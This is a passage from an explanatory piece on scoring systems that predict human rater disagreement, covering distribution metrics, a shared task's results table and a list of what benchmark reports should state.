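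The organizers dropped cross-entropy, which earlier rounds had used, because later research found that it behaves counterintuitively. They used Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance, which weights misplaced probability by how far it has to move, for numerical scales.

Rating scales need a measure other than Manhattan distance, as one item shows. Four raters judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are paraphrases, on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. One system might put all its probability on 1, close to the average, and another might put half on −2 and half on 3. Both get the worst possible Manhattan distance of 2, because neither put any probability on a score that a rater gave. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the predicted scores are from the raters' scores. It is 3.25 for the first system and 1.25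 for the second, so the system that predicted the split does much better.

The baseline in the table always gives the most common distribution or label from the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores on different datasets aren't comparable.

| Dataset | People in the rater pool | Distribution: baseline | Distribution: best system | Individual raters: baseline | Individual raters: best system |
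|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | 872 | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony, yes or no, nine languages | 506 | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase, rated −5 to 5 | 4 | 3.231 | 0.983 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference, one or more of three labels | 4 | 0.595 | 0.233 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gives a language model as many of a rater's earlier answers as possible and predicts that rater's next answer. Like the other two top systems, it builds the distribution from predictions for individual raters. The earlier answers helped Opt-ICL a great deal, while adding demographics made almost no difference. Another team, McMaster, gained from using nationality and ethnicity with a smaller model, so the value of background information depends on what other information the system has.

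The large gains on paraphrase and inference call for some caution. Raters in both datasets had explained their labels, and the leading systems used the explanations as input. These explanations make the labels much easier to predict, and a deployed model wouldn't have them. As Leonardelli and colleagues note, every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well systems predict new raters' labels.

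On irony, only the winner predicted individual raters significantly better than the baseline. Its score of 0.422 for predicting label distributions means it was off by about 21 percentage points on an average item. Part of that error comes from the reference, because each item had only about five raters. If a system knew that 30% of all possible raters would call a reply ironic, it would still be off by 17 points on average, because five raters can produce only 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. With 20 raters per item, the average error would be about 8 points.

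### What a distribution score hides

Suppose ten raters label a calm legal question, and five call it sensitive. The two groups may have applied different criteria, or all ten raters may have found the question unclear and guessed. The label shares are 50–50 either way, and a model that predicts 50–50 gets a perfect score. From this score alone, a team couldn't tell whether to write better guidelines, ask two questions or build an assistant that responds differently to different users.

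As with reward models, predicting each rater's own answers can separate consistent disagreement from guessing, because guesses are unpredictable. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The weak results on irony could mean that raters were inconsistent or that the systems hadn't learned the raters' criteria, and only having the same raters label the same items again would show which.

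### What a benchmark report should state

Most of this information costs little to publish once a team has collected the labels. A report on a benchmark with human reference labels should include:

- The number of raters per item, and whether the same people rated everything. If 40% of a large population would dissent on an item, three raters will still all agree 28% of the time, and the item will look settled. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that models trained on a three-way inference task needed about 10 raters per item to match the distribution of labels, but 20 to 50 to identify which items people disagree about.
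- The label scheme, its version and the instructions that raters saw, including whether they could give more than one answer. If a model supplied any labels, the report should name the model and include its prompt.
- Agreement for each category as well as overall. A and B agree on 60% of conversations. Of all the times either of them used "sensitive", the other agreed 50% of the time, compared with 67% for "not sensitive". Breaking the results down further by content shows complete agreement on the conversations that are both legal and distressed or neither, and none on the rest.
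- The share of contested items, with the rule for calling an item contested. With ten raters who each slip 5% of the time, 40% of perfectly clear items will have at least one dissenter. Requiring at least three votes on each side reduces that to about 1%, and still catches about 82% of items on which 40% of people would dissent. Scores on contested and uncontested items should appear separately.
- The ranking of systems under each plausible scheme and scoring rule, with ties where the differences could be due to chance. Against A's labels, the five systems above rank A's classifier first, then "either", "both", B's classifier and the one that marks nothing. Against B's labels, B's classifier comes first and "both" second, "either" ties with marking nothing, and A's classifier comes last.
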